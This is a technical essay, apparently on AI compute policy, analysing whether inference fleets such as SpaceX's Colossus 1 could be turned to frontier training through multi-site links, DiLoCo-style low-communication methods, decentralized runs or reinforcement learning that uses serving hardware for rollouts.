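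If the same 230,000 GPUs serve models in independent groups of 16, each failure disables only one of the 14,375 groups. Even if every repair took a full day, about 110 groups, less than 1 percent of the total, would be out of service at any time. The different chip types also cause little trouble, because the operator can build each group from one type and send fewer requests to the slower groups. Colossus 1 could therefore be an excellent place to serve Claude even if it is a poor addition to a training cluster.

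### Anthropic's shortage and SpaceX's share offering

The lease can also be explained without a technical failure, because Anthropic, the developer of Claude, badly needed chips. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company had been struggling to meet demand from developers and had imposed strict usage caps. Anthropic raised those caps when it announced in May 2026 that it would take all of Colossus 1. According to ServeTheHome, Anthropic approached SpaceX.

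SpaceX had spare capacity and was about to sell shares to the public. Bug.hr reports that monthly downloads of the Grok app fell from over 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, so there were fewer users to serve. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Google also took a lease for $920 million a month, according to 卜, who puts the two deals together at about $26 billion a year. This income was a central argument for SpaceX's valuation. Critics called the prices too high. By November 2026, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting out computing power, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

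The size of Anthropic's lease is the best evidence for this commercial explanation. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the lease at roughly 325,000 GPUs, about 95,000 more than Colossus 1 holds, and the prospectus confirms that it includes capacity at Colossus 2. SpaceX was therefore also renting out chips at the site where it trains Grok 5. If the lease covers 325,000 GPUs, Anthropic pays about $5.30 per GPU-hour, more than twice the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. That price could persuade an owner to rent out a cluster even if it worked well for training.

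Both explanations are probably true. SpaceX wanted rental income anyway, and the trouble with joining the campuses would explain why it gave up all of Colossus 1 but only part of Colossus 2.

If the technical trouble was as serious as Bloomberg's sources suggest, the owner of several inference campuses should expect at least as much trouble, because xAI had already run jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs and its sites had networks built for training. But SpaceX did not need to solve the problem, since it had a newer cluster and a customer for the old one. A government that needed all three campuses for one run would have kept working on it.

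If the lease was mainly commercial, Colossus 1 is still a training cluster, though it now serves users. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and Musk has said that SpaceX might need the capacity back. The notice period and a 52-day training run would together take 142 days, plus the time engineers need to get the whole site running a single job again. A government could order SpaceX to skip the notice period.

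A tenant can start training before its lease ends. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) describes another SpaceX customer, the start-up Reflection AI, as still training its models. Anthropic could stop serving Claude from Colossus 1 and train there too, if it had enough chips elsewhere for its users or was willing to turn them away.

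## Training one model across distant sites

Nvidia has trained one model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, so an owner whose inference fleet is spread over several regions may be able to train on it without moving the chips. However, SpaceX gave up on joining campuses little more than ten miles apart. Distant sites can train synchronously over very fast links, as a single cluster would, or they can use low-communication training, in which each site works alone for many steps before the sites combine their results.

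### Ordinary training over fast links

Synchronous training across sites uses data parallelism, with at least one complete copy of the model at each site. Suppose the 100,000 H100s from the earlier example are split evenly between two sites. The gradient of the trillion-weight model is 2 TB. With two participants, the ring formula gives

2 × 1/2 × 2 TB = 2 TB per site and step,

or 16 trillion bits. This takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second.

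The calculations for one step take about 9.5 seconds. If the chips wait for the exchange to finish, the slower link makes each step 18 times as long, and a run of 5e26 FLOP takes about seven years instead of 145 days. With the faster link, the run takes 169 days.

A single pair of optical fibers can carry more than ten terabits per second. Meta sends 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second through each pair between its AI sites, a total of 51.2 terabits per second. At that speed the exchange takes 0.3 seconds and lengthens the run by about 3 percent. Software can hide part of the delay by sending the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still computing those of the earlier layers.

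Larger batches also help because they make the exchanges less frequent. With batches of 220 million tokens, about the most that seems useful for a run of this size, a step takes 33 seconds, and exchanging data over a link of 10 terabits per second adds only 5 percent. Using more chips shortens each step, so the exchange adds proportionally more time. A million H100s would finish the original step in under a second, and an exchange of 1.6 seconds would almost triple its length.

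### What Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have published

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several data center buildings in this way, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that the run took between 5e25 and 5e26 FLOP. The upper end would equal the frontier run in the example. But Epoch AI suspects the chips were in two to four buildings close to each other, so the case resembles Meta's five buildings more than a fleet spread over several regions.

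In a May 2025 test over a much greater distance, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 km apart and reported about 96 percent of the speed of a single site. The test used only about 3,000 GPUs. With 100,000 GPUs and the same batch, each step would be over 30 times shorter, so the link would need over 30 times the bandwidth to keep the same efficiency.

Microsoft is building a network for large training runs that connects sites in several regions, including its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. The company said in late 2025 that it had added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. This expansion shows that Microsoft takes multi-site training seriously, but only a measured run would show how efficient the network is.

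### Epoch AI's design for 23 sites

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI examined synchronous training at 100 times the scale of the frontier run in the example. It looked for places in the eastern United States where power plants had spare capacity, and planned a data center near each one.

| | Epoch AI's design |
|---|---|
| Sites | 23, near gas plants with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare |
| Fiber | a ring of 4,800 km |
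| Chips | about 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs, drawing 10 GW in total |
| Model | 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active per token |
| Training text | 2,000 trillion tokens, in batches of 1.1 billion |
| Utilization | 30 percent |
| Size and length of the run | 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days |

The run has 1.8 million steps, so each may take about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows exchanging gradients between sites to add 5 percent to each step, or about a quarter of a second. The gradient has 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, which a link of 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites carries in about 190 milliseconds. The signal delay around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. Even if the chips sit idle during the exchanges, the run takes at most five days longer than on a single site.

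Such a link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it would cost less than 1 percent as much as the data centers, even excluding their chips. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $410 million, with $290 million for the fiber and its installation and $120 million for the switches.

The study is a calculation that assumes each site already works well internally. It also leaves out the equipment that amplifies the signal along the way, which Epoch AI expects to cost only a few million dollars. Even if that estimate is right, leaving out the equipment may be too optimistic about how long the network would take to build. Neighboring sites on the ring are 209 km apart on average, and Meta says that links longer than 150 km need intermediate amplification sites. With so many fibers, these sites would be large, and they would need their own permits and construction.

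Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get the power for it, because every link between sites is another thing that can fail. The owner of an inference fleet has less choice, since its chips and power are already spread across different sites, but it would need far less fiber than Epoch AI's design. Digging costs about $53,000 per km, so a new cable between two sites 500 km apart would cost around $27 million, less than six days' rent for 100,000 GPUs at $2 per hour each.

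### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Owners who can't get such a link need a different training method. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed the one that most later work builds on. The name stands for distributed low-communication training, and the authors worked at Google DeepMind. One round goes like this:

1. All k sites start with the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own part of the text for H steps, the inner steps. It does this just as an ordinary cluster would, with a version of Adam, and exchanges nothing with the other sites. Site i ends up with the weights θᵢ.
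3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared ones: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. The result shows how far, and in which direction, the site has moved every weight.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. A second optimizer uses the average to change the shared weights. This is the outer update. It keeps a running total v of earlier averages, known as momentum, and calculates v ← μv + Δ and then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv). The constants μ and η set how much the past counts and how large the change is.
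6. Every site receives the new shared weights, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07, so plain averaging would give 0.93. With momentum, the weight moves further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction, and less far if they moved it the other way. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly.

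The difference contains as much data as a gradient, so each exchange takes as long as before. A larger H saves time by making exchanges less frequent. But the longer the sites train alone, the further their copies drift apart, and averaging several good models does not necessarily produce a good one.

In the main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model with 150 million weights and exchanged results every 500 steps. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of text and arithmetic reached 15.30, although it exchanged gradients 500 times as often. Ordinary training that spread the same text over eight times as many steps did better, at 14.72, but took eight times as long. Raising the number of steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 worsened perplexity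 by only 2.9 percent. The models in the paper were tiny, though, with at most 400 million weights.

### The example with one exchange every 100 steps

If the two sites in the example exchange results every 100 steps, they calculate for 945 seconds between exchanges. The lengths below hold if the chips wait during each exchange and the model needs no extra training to make up for exchanging results less often.

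| Link between the sites | Time per exchange | Run with an exchange every step | Run with an exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits/s | 160 s | about 7 years | 169 days |
| 1 terabit/s | 16 s | 390 days | 147 days |
| 10 terabits/s | 1.6 s | 169 days | 145 days |

INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, had a similar ratio of communication to calculation in an actual training run. The start-up Prime Intellect trained it over the internet with 100 inner steps per round. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the participants calculated for about 38 minutes in each round and then exchanged results for seven, which lengthened the run by 18 percent.

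The chips don't have to wait if the exchange happens in the background. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a version that divides the weights into fragments, sends them one after another while training continues, and rounds the differences to 4 bits. In the example, sending 16 trillion bits over 945 seconds takes 17 gigabits per second, or just over 4 with 4-bit numbers. A few ordinary leased lines can carry that much, which makes it difficult for any rule to prevent training by limiting the links between sites.

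### Does the model get worse?

The table assumed that splitting training across sites doesn't reduce the model's quality, but it may, and any loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that training at eight sites instead of one takes 1.5 times as many FLOP to get an equally good model. If every eightfold increase in sites multiplies the FLOP needed by 1.5, two sites would need only about 15 percent more than one site, while 10,000 sites would need six times as many.

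This slowdown is tolerable for an owner with a few large sites. Eight sites with 12,500 H100s each would need 218 days to do the equivalent of the 145-day run, while one of them alone would need more than three years.

Newer experiments by Google suggest that the loss may be smaller in larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares ordinary training with a new version of the method on models of up to 9 billion weights. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, in percent:

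| Model | Text, ordinary | Text, eight groups | Images, ordinary | Images, eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 52.3 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
| 5 billion weights | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion weights | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The two larger models do as well on text as their ordinarily trained counterparts, but all three are slightly worse on images. Longer training seems to remove this difference. When the Google team trained the smallest model on 1.3 trillion tokens, training in eight groups gave better results than ordinary training on both text and images. The comparison that used the most compute trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which took about 3e22 FLOP. A frontier run of 5e26 FLOP is about 17,000 times larger, so the trend would have to hold far beyond the scale tested.

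### Groups that don't wait for each other

In the original DiLoCo, one slow or broken site still holds up all the others at the end of each round. Google's new version removes this wait. A separate program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared weights. At each step, it collects one of 24 fragments of the weights from whichever groups are ready, merges the results, and sends the new fragment back. Groups that have processed more text count for more in the merge. The groups don't stop to wait for the syncer either.

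In a simulation of eight data centers with one-second training steps, ordinary training of a model with 5 billion weights needed 198 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time. The new method needed 3.3, or 0.84 with 4-bit numbers. If the 4-bit requirement grows in proportion to the model and shrinks as steps get longer, the trillion-weight example with its 9.5-second steps would need about 18 gigabits per second. Rounding to 2 bits increased the model's error by 32 percent, so the numbers can't get much smaller than 4 bits.

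Google also tested the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which the paper says existing internet connections between data centers can roughly provide. The run was about as fast as one with all the chips in the same place, and more than 20 times faster than ordinary training over the same links. The paper calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning ordinary training between regions would arrange more bandwidth first.

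Three other results matter for an owner of inference sites.

**Mixed chips** cause less trouble. Google combined two generations of its TPU chips, with the slowest group 18 percent behind the fastest, and then made the speeds differ by another 10 percent. The chips were busy 100 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when every group had to wait for the rest, and the model was about as good. This result depended on a short grace period in which the syncer waits for groups that are nearly done. Without it, the average score on images was 25.7 instead of 37.0.

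When a chip fails, only its group stops. In a simulation of 150,000 chips that each fail once a year, training split across eight groups did useful work 98 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for ordinary training that can continue without the broken machines.

**Spare capacity** can be used even if it is free for only part of the day. The Google team simulated a day-night cycle in which four groups trained all the time and twelve more joined whenever they were free. The run took 62 percent of the original time, compared with 80 percent for ordinary training. When only one extra group came and went, ordinary training became slower. An owner with a fleet like DeepSeek's, but spread over several regions, could therefore add each region's idle chips at night.

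A site that joins must first copy the model and its optimizer state from another site. For a trillion weights this is about 12 TB, which takes 16 minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Google's method allows 24 steps for the copying before the rest of the system has to wait. In the example that is less than four minutes, so a site that comes and goes would need a link of about 420 gigabits per second. If the site serves users while it trains, the exchanges also compete with user requests. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem and looks for times when an exchange won't disturb the service.

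### The largest runs over the internet

Covenant-72B is probably the largest documented low-communication run of 2026, measured in FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave without permission. They earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. Templar, the project behind the model, started the run on September 12, 2025, and announced the finished model in March 2026.

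Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8e23 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per weight and token for 72 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens. A frontier run of 5e26 FLOP is roughly 1,000 times larger. The 100,000 H100s in the example could do all the arithmetic for Covenant-72B in about three and a half hours.

The run was small because it had few chips. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports about 20 participants with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each, or about 160 GPUs. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) reports that more than 70 took part over the whole run. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, close to Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. But this is weak evidence of how much rare exchanges hurt the model, because developers have learned to choose better training text since 2023. A fair test would compare it with the same model trained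 on the same text in one cluster.

Orion-100B is a larger model than Covenant-72B, but its training run is smaller. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it the largest pretraining run over the open internet. The run splits the model's 100 billion weights into 16 pipeline stages and trains at about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data center. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the hardware is 48 A100s in five data centers. At the 30 percent utilization Cruz reports, those GPUs would need more than three years to do as much arithmetic as Covenant-72B's training took.

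| | Weights | Where it trained | FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | over the internet | 6e22 | about as good as an ordinary model with similar compute |
| Google's largest quality test by compute | 5 billion | eight groups | 3e22 | 69.8 percent on text, compared with 70.1 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | about 20 participants at a time | 4.8e23 | close to Llama 2 70B |
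| Orion-100B | 100 billion | five data centers | early in its run | 65 percent of normal speed |

BlockEden.xyz also reported plans to train a model with a trillion weights on the same network as Covenant-72B. Training all trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 26 years with 160 B200s at 40 percent utilization, so the project would first have to attract many more chips.

### Is the method or the money the limit?

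People disagree about why these runs are so far behind the frontier. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil thinks that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable, and that the problem gets worse as models grow.

Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years if the upload speed is 60 megabits per second and the computers exchange data at every training step.

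But Epoch AI argues that low-communication methods have changed this, and that developers have not yet combined them all. The INTELLECT-1 training run exchanged 8-bit numbers and paused computation during each exchange. Sending only a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that its developers lack the chips and money.

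Decentralized training runs are still much smaller than frontier runs, but they are catching up quickly. Epoch AI finds that the largest decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the two would meet in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralized developers can find enough chips to sustain that growth. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.4e18 FLOP per second at its peak, enough for a run of 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could support a run of 3e27 FLOP.

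For a company or state that already owns a large inference fleet, the two sides disagree much less than it seems. Erdil objects to training on ordinary computers over the internet, but he considers training across several small data centers possible. The main obstacle Epoch AI identifies, a shortage of chips, doesn't apply to such an owner. It is still uncertain how much quality a model would lose if trained this way with a thousand times the FLOP of Covenant-72B. Most of the evidence suggests a modest loss, which the owner can reduce by exchanging results between sites more often than volunteers on the internet can.

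### China's linked data centers

China has a strong incentive to combine distant sites. Since 2022, its government has promoted computing hubs in eight regions through a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". US export rules also make it harder for China to fill one giant site with the best chips.

In December 2025, Chinese state media reported that a research network, the Future Network Test Facility, could join data centers across 2,000 km and reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. Project leader Liu Yunjie said that a training step for a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes about 16 seconds on this network and would take more than 20 seconds longer without it. Chinese telecom operators have announced tests over shorter distances with efficiencies of 95 percent or more.

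These are the developers' own claims, and an efficiency figure means little without the number of chips, the model size and the bandwidth. The claims are physically plausible, though. A model with 300 billion weights has a gradient of 0.6 TB. Exchanging it between two sites in 2 percent of a 16-second step requires 15 terabits per second, less than a third of what Meta sends through one pair of fibers.

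Engineers at the state-owned operator China Mobile also helped develop DiLoCoX, a low-communication training method published in June 2025. 0G, the company that developed it with them, says the method works for a model with 107 billion weights and is 357 times faster than ordinary gradient averaging. However, the test used a link of only 1 gigabit per second, on which one ordinary exchange would take about half an hour, so almost any method that exchanges less data would be far faster. The test was of the training software and did not produce a finished model, so it is better evidence for the method than for China's ability to run a large training job across its regional hubs.

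### How long the links take to arrange

How soon an owner can start depends on whether fiber is already in the ground. The waits below are rough estimates for an ordinary commercial order.

| Link | What the owner has to do | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Existing connections, a few gigabits/s | reserve capacity for training | days |
| Leased lines of 100 to 400 gigabits/s | order them from a network operator | 1 to 4 months |
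| Unused fiber that is already in the ground | lease it and install equipment at both ends | 3 to 9 months |
| New cable over a few dozen km | get permits and dig | 6 to 18 months |
| New cable over hundreds of km | get permits, dig and build amplifier sites | 2 years or more |

Meta usually has to lay new fiber between its AI sites, because there isn't enough fiber in the ground for the capacity it wants. The connection between one pair of sites has twice the capacity of the global network Meta built over the previous ten years. The company describes long cables to new data centers as painful to build, and now lays rings of fiber around metropolitan areas in advance to connect new sites faster. For sites up to 10 km apart, it can use simpler optical parts, but each fiber then carries only a 64th as much data.

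Synchronous training in the two-site example needs only one pair of fibers, which an owner may well be able to lease on a busy route. A government could also order an operator to hand over a pair that others are using, which would shorten the wait to the time needed to install and test the equipment.

Even so, waiting for the fiber would rarely be worthwhile. With background exchanges over ordinary leased lines and 15 percent more FLOP to make up for lost quality, the run takes about 166 days, compared with 150 for synchronous training over a dedicated fiber pair. The owner would finish sooner by waiting only if the fiber were ready within about 16 days of the leased lines. An owner who starts with low-communication training could presumably also switch to synchronous training mid-run, once the fiber is ready, because both sites hold complete copies of the model.

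## Reinforcement learning on hardware built to serve models

Even low-communication training requires every site to run the backward pass and exchange results with the others. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips do neither. They generate text with a finished copy of the model, as they would for customers, and a smaller cluster uses that text to change the weights. An owner can therefore do much of this stage of training on unmodified serving hardware.

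### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and teaches a model to complete whole tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program. The developer supplies the tasks and a way to score the results, but no answers for the model to imitate. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, describe the standard open-source method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. One step goes like this:

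1. Inference chips run the model on each task several times, usually 8 or 16. Each attempt is a rollout, and it takes the same prefill and decoding as a customer's request.
2. A program scores every rollout, for example by running the code that the model wrote in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. This mostly needs ordinary processors. If no program can judge the result, as with an essay, another model does, which is inference again.
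3. The trainer compares each score with the average of its group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The trainer then changes the weights to make the successful rollouts more likely and the failures less likely. This involves a backward pass, gradients and an optimizer, so it needs a training cluster.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the inference chips, which load them and continue with the next tasks.

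If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the group provides no training signal. Developers therefore discard many of the rollouts they generate, which further raises the share of inference.

The chips that generate rollouts can work in independent groups, as they do when serving users. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) ran each eight-GPU server separately in *INTELLECT-3* and found that total output grew in proportion to the number of servers. No user is waiting for the rollouts, so operators can tune the chips for total output rather than quick replies. To increase total output, Prime Intellect, which trained INTELLECT-3, recommends spreading a large model's experts over 32 or more GPUs, much as DeepSeek does to serve its users.

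### What has to travel between sites

Rollouts are small because they are text. Senghaas and colleagues used 256 tasks per step with 16 attempts each, and no attempt could exceed 65,536 tokens. Each step therefore produced at most 268 million tokens, or about 1.1 GB at 4 bytes per token. A link of 100 gigabits per second can transfer this in about a tenth of a second.

The weights are much larger. A trillion weights at one byte each make 1 TB, which takes 80 seconds to send over the same link. But the trainer sends them only once per step, and in the INTELLECT-3 run a step took about 1,500 seconds. If a trillion-weight model had steps of the same length, the link would be busy about 5 percent of the time. By contrast, synchronous pretraining across two sites in the earlier example would need 160 seconds of transfer on this link for every 9.5 seconds of calculation.

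Some developers send the trainer more than text. In a mixture-of-experts model, tiny rounding differences can make the trainer pick different experts for a token than the inference software did, which adds noise to the update. Cursor, which makes coding software, therefore records the choice of experts for every token and sends it with the text, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). With 60 layers, eight experts per layer and 2 bytes per choice, that would add nearly 1 KB per token. The largest possible batch would grow to about 260 GB and take 21 seconds to send, still less than the weights.

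The trainer can also avoid sending most of the weights, because only about 0.5 percent of them change on the inference chips in any one step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning changes weights in very small steps, while inference chips store them in a coarse number format. Near 0.01, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. With a learning rate of 0.0000003, Adam moves a weight in the trainer's 32-bit copy by roughly that amount per step, so the weight takes about 200 steps to reach the next BF16 number.

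*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) uses this to cut the traffic about a hundredfold without losing any information. Cursor does something similar and reports that the changes to its trillion-weight model come to "a handful of gigabytes" per step. Assuming 5 GB, the transfer times are:

| Link to the inference site | All weights (1 TB) | Only the changes (5 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits/s | 80 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
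| 10 gigabits/s | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 1 gigabit/s | 2.2 hours | 40 seconds |

### Learning from slightly old rollouts

In the simplest arrangement, the inference chips wait for new weights after each batch, and the trainer waits for the slowest rollout. Asynchronous training removes most of this waiting. The inference chips keep generating rollouts with their current weights while the trainer processes the previous batch, so the trainer learns from rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. *Relax* (2026), which describes training software that supports both arrangements, reports substantially higher output when generation and training run at the same time on separate clusters.

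If the rollouts are too old, they no longer reflect how the current model behaves, and learning suffers. Published systems tolerate delays of several steps:

| Source | Delay | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 2 steps | setting of the main run |
| INTELLECT-2 | up to 4 steps | small test, as good as training without delay |
| INTELLECT-3 | up to 8 steps | limit in the main run |
| Chen and colleagues | up to 16 steps | limit in their experiments |

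The INTELLECT-2 test is the most direct evidence because it included a comparison without delay, but its model had only 1.5 billion weights. Engineers chose the higher figures as limits, and most rollouts were probably less delayed. The safe delay also depends on the algorithm. When Senghaas and colleagues tested a delay of eight steps, one common algorithm collapsed while the one they were using at the time kept learning.

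Inference chips can also load new weights in the middle of a rollout and continue the same text with them. Without this, steps in the INTELLECT-3 run took more than twice as long.

With steps of 1,500 seconds, a full set of weights sent at 1 gigabit per second would be five steps old when it arrived and almost eleven steps old when the next set replaced it, which is over the INTELLECT-3 limit. At 10 gigabits per second, it would arrive after about half a step. If the trainer sends only the changes to the weights, even the slowest link in the table is fast enough.

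### INTELLECT-2 used volunteers' chips

Prime Intellect ran the first large test with scattered hardware in the spring of 2025, when it spent two weeks training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). Volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on whatever GPUs they had, and anyone could join or leave during the run. Prime Intellect updated the weights on a cluster it trusted.

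The cluster split the 62 GB of weights into pieces and sent them through relay servers, so volunteers could begin downloading before the relays had the whole file. The weights reached everyone in 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits per second. The volunteers' chips kept generating with older weights while the new ones downloaded.

In the main run, the volunteers needed about 29 minutes after each transfer to deliver enough rollouts, while the cluster needed 21 minutes for its part of a step. Jaghouar and colleagues call the overlap nearly perfect, but judging by these times, the training GPUs seem to have sometimes had to wait. The project also had to check that volunteers had used the right model. Someone who owns all the data centers can skip those checks.

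The model itself improved only a little. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and the scores (in percent) changed as follows:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute this to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already gone through. This explanation is plausible, but it means INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that the logistics work than that scattered chips can produce a much stronger model.

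### Larger runs since then

Cursor's Composer 2 is stronger evidence on both counts. It has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active per token, and is based on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights. Cursor rented inference from Fireworks AI, whose clusters in the United States and Europe had no direct connection to the training cluster. The trainer uploaded the changed weights to ordinary cloud storage, and each inference cluster downloaded them. An inference service failed partly or completely several times, but the training job kept running.

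On Cursor's own programming test, the score rose from 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 percent for Composer 2. Some of that gain comes from additional pretraining on code before the reinforcement learning. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent. Kimi's developer reports 73.0 percent for its model on that test, but Cursor measured 65.1 percent with its own setup.

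Other projects have used chips and software intended for serving. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test that ran trainers in one data center and rollouts on "inference-optimized" Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100 and H20) in another. With a conventional transfer, every inference GPU waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. The new software sent one copy between the sites and distributed it locally, so only the first two GPUs waited, for 2.5 seconds. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same inference software for paying customers and for rollouts. That software can start a new copy of a model within seconds.

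*RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi) reports a small run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated rollouts for a model with 8.3 billion weights while a single B200 did the training. The share of biomedical questions the model answered correctly rose from 29 to 63 percent.

### How many chips do each job

INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion weights, ran in a single cluster rather than over the internet, so its split of chips reflects what worked best without slow links. Senghaas and colleagues used 44 servers for rollouts and 16 for updates. Chen and colleagues published splits for 2026 from their own experiments with open models:

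| Run | GPUs for rollouts | GPUs for updates | Time the trainer spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 352 | 128 | – |
| Qwen3-235B, long answers | 192 | 64 | 30 percent |
| Qwen3-235B, partial rollouts | 64 | 32 | 60 percent |
| Qwen3-235B, newer GPUs | 24 | 48 | 30 to 60 percent |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 74 percent |

In all four of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the trainer could process rollouts faster than it received them. In the run with long answers, it could process 2.75 rollouts per second but received only 1.95. Matching the two rates would have taken about 270 GPUs for rollouts, four times as many as for updates. In the GLM-5 run, the trainer could process rollouts five times as fast as they arrived, so a balanced split would have been five chips for rollouts to one for updates. More than half of the GLM-5 tasks were too easy to teach the model anything, and with harder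 tasks, fewer chips for rollouts would have been enough. Jaghouar and colleagues report a similar ratio for INTELLECT-2, with 4 to 4.5 times as much computing for rollouts as for updates.

At a ratio of four inference GPUs to one training GPU, the owner of 100,000 H100s would need only 20,000 of them in a training cluster, fewer than Meta put into a single building in 2023. The other 80,000 could stay where they are, spread across any number of data centers.

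### Can data centers across the United States contribute to one model?

*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, July 2025) claimed that reinforcement learning lets many large data centers around the United States contribute to one model without being synchronized. It described this as an advantage for OpenAI, which had more total computing power than Meta. If this is right, a company's total number of chips matters more for training than the size of its largest site.

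A month earlier, Patel and Kourabi (2025) were more cautious in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. They agreed that the work did not have to happen in one place, but wrote that "the jury is out" on how far developers could spread it. They knew of at least one AI company that used idle inference clusters to generate training data at almost no extra cost.

Composer 2 has since confirmed the technical claim for a model with a trillion weights and sites separated by an ocean. Composer 2 doesn't show that the method works with a hundred thousand chips, and experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest what could go wrong. In the run with long answers, they discarded 60 percent of the rollouts they had started, mainly to avoid waiting for a few very long ones. When they ran 960 rollouts at once in another experiment, some sandboxes failed to start or took an hour to start. Neither problem comes from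 the distance between sites, and both also occur within a single data center.

### What serving hardware cannot provide

Reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from. INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 all started from models that other companies had trained. An owner without such a model has to pretrain one first, which requires a conventional cluster or low-communication training.

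The updates also need a training cluster. INTELLECT-3's servers were connected at 400 gigabits per second, and the engineers tested the network before every run. Sending only the changed weights doesn't reduce the gradient traffic between servers, because almost every number in a gradient is new at each step.

The inference chips' calculations also have to match the trainer's almost exactly. Senghaas and colleagues found that training and inference software can assign clearly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, and that this can crash a run after several days. They solved this by leaving out tokens whose two probabilities differ too much. Cursor's trainer uses the same 4-bit number format in its forward pass as Cursor's inference chips. Matching the calculations would probably be harder for an owner with several types of chips, particularly if some are as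 unusual as Groq's.

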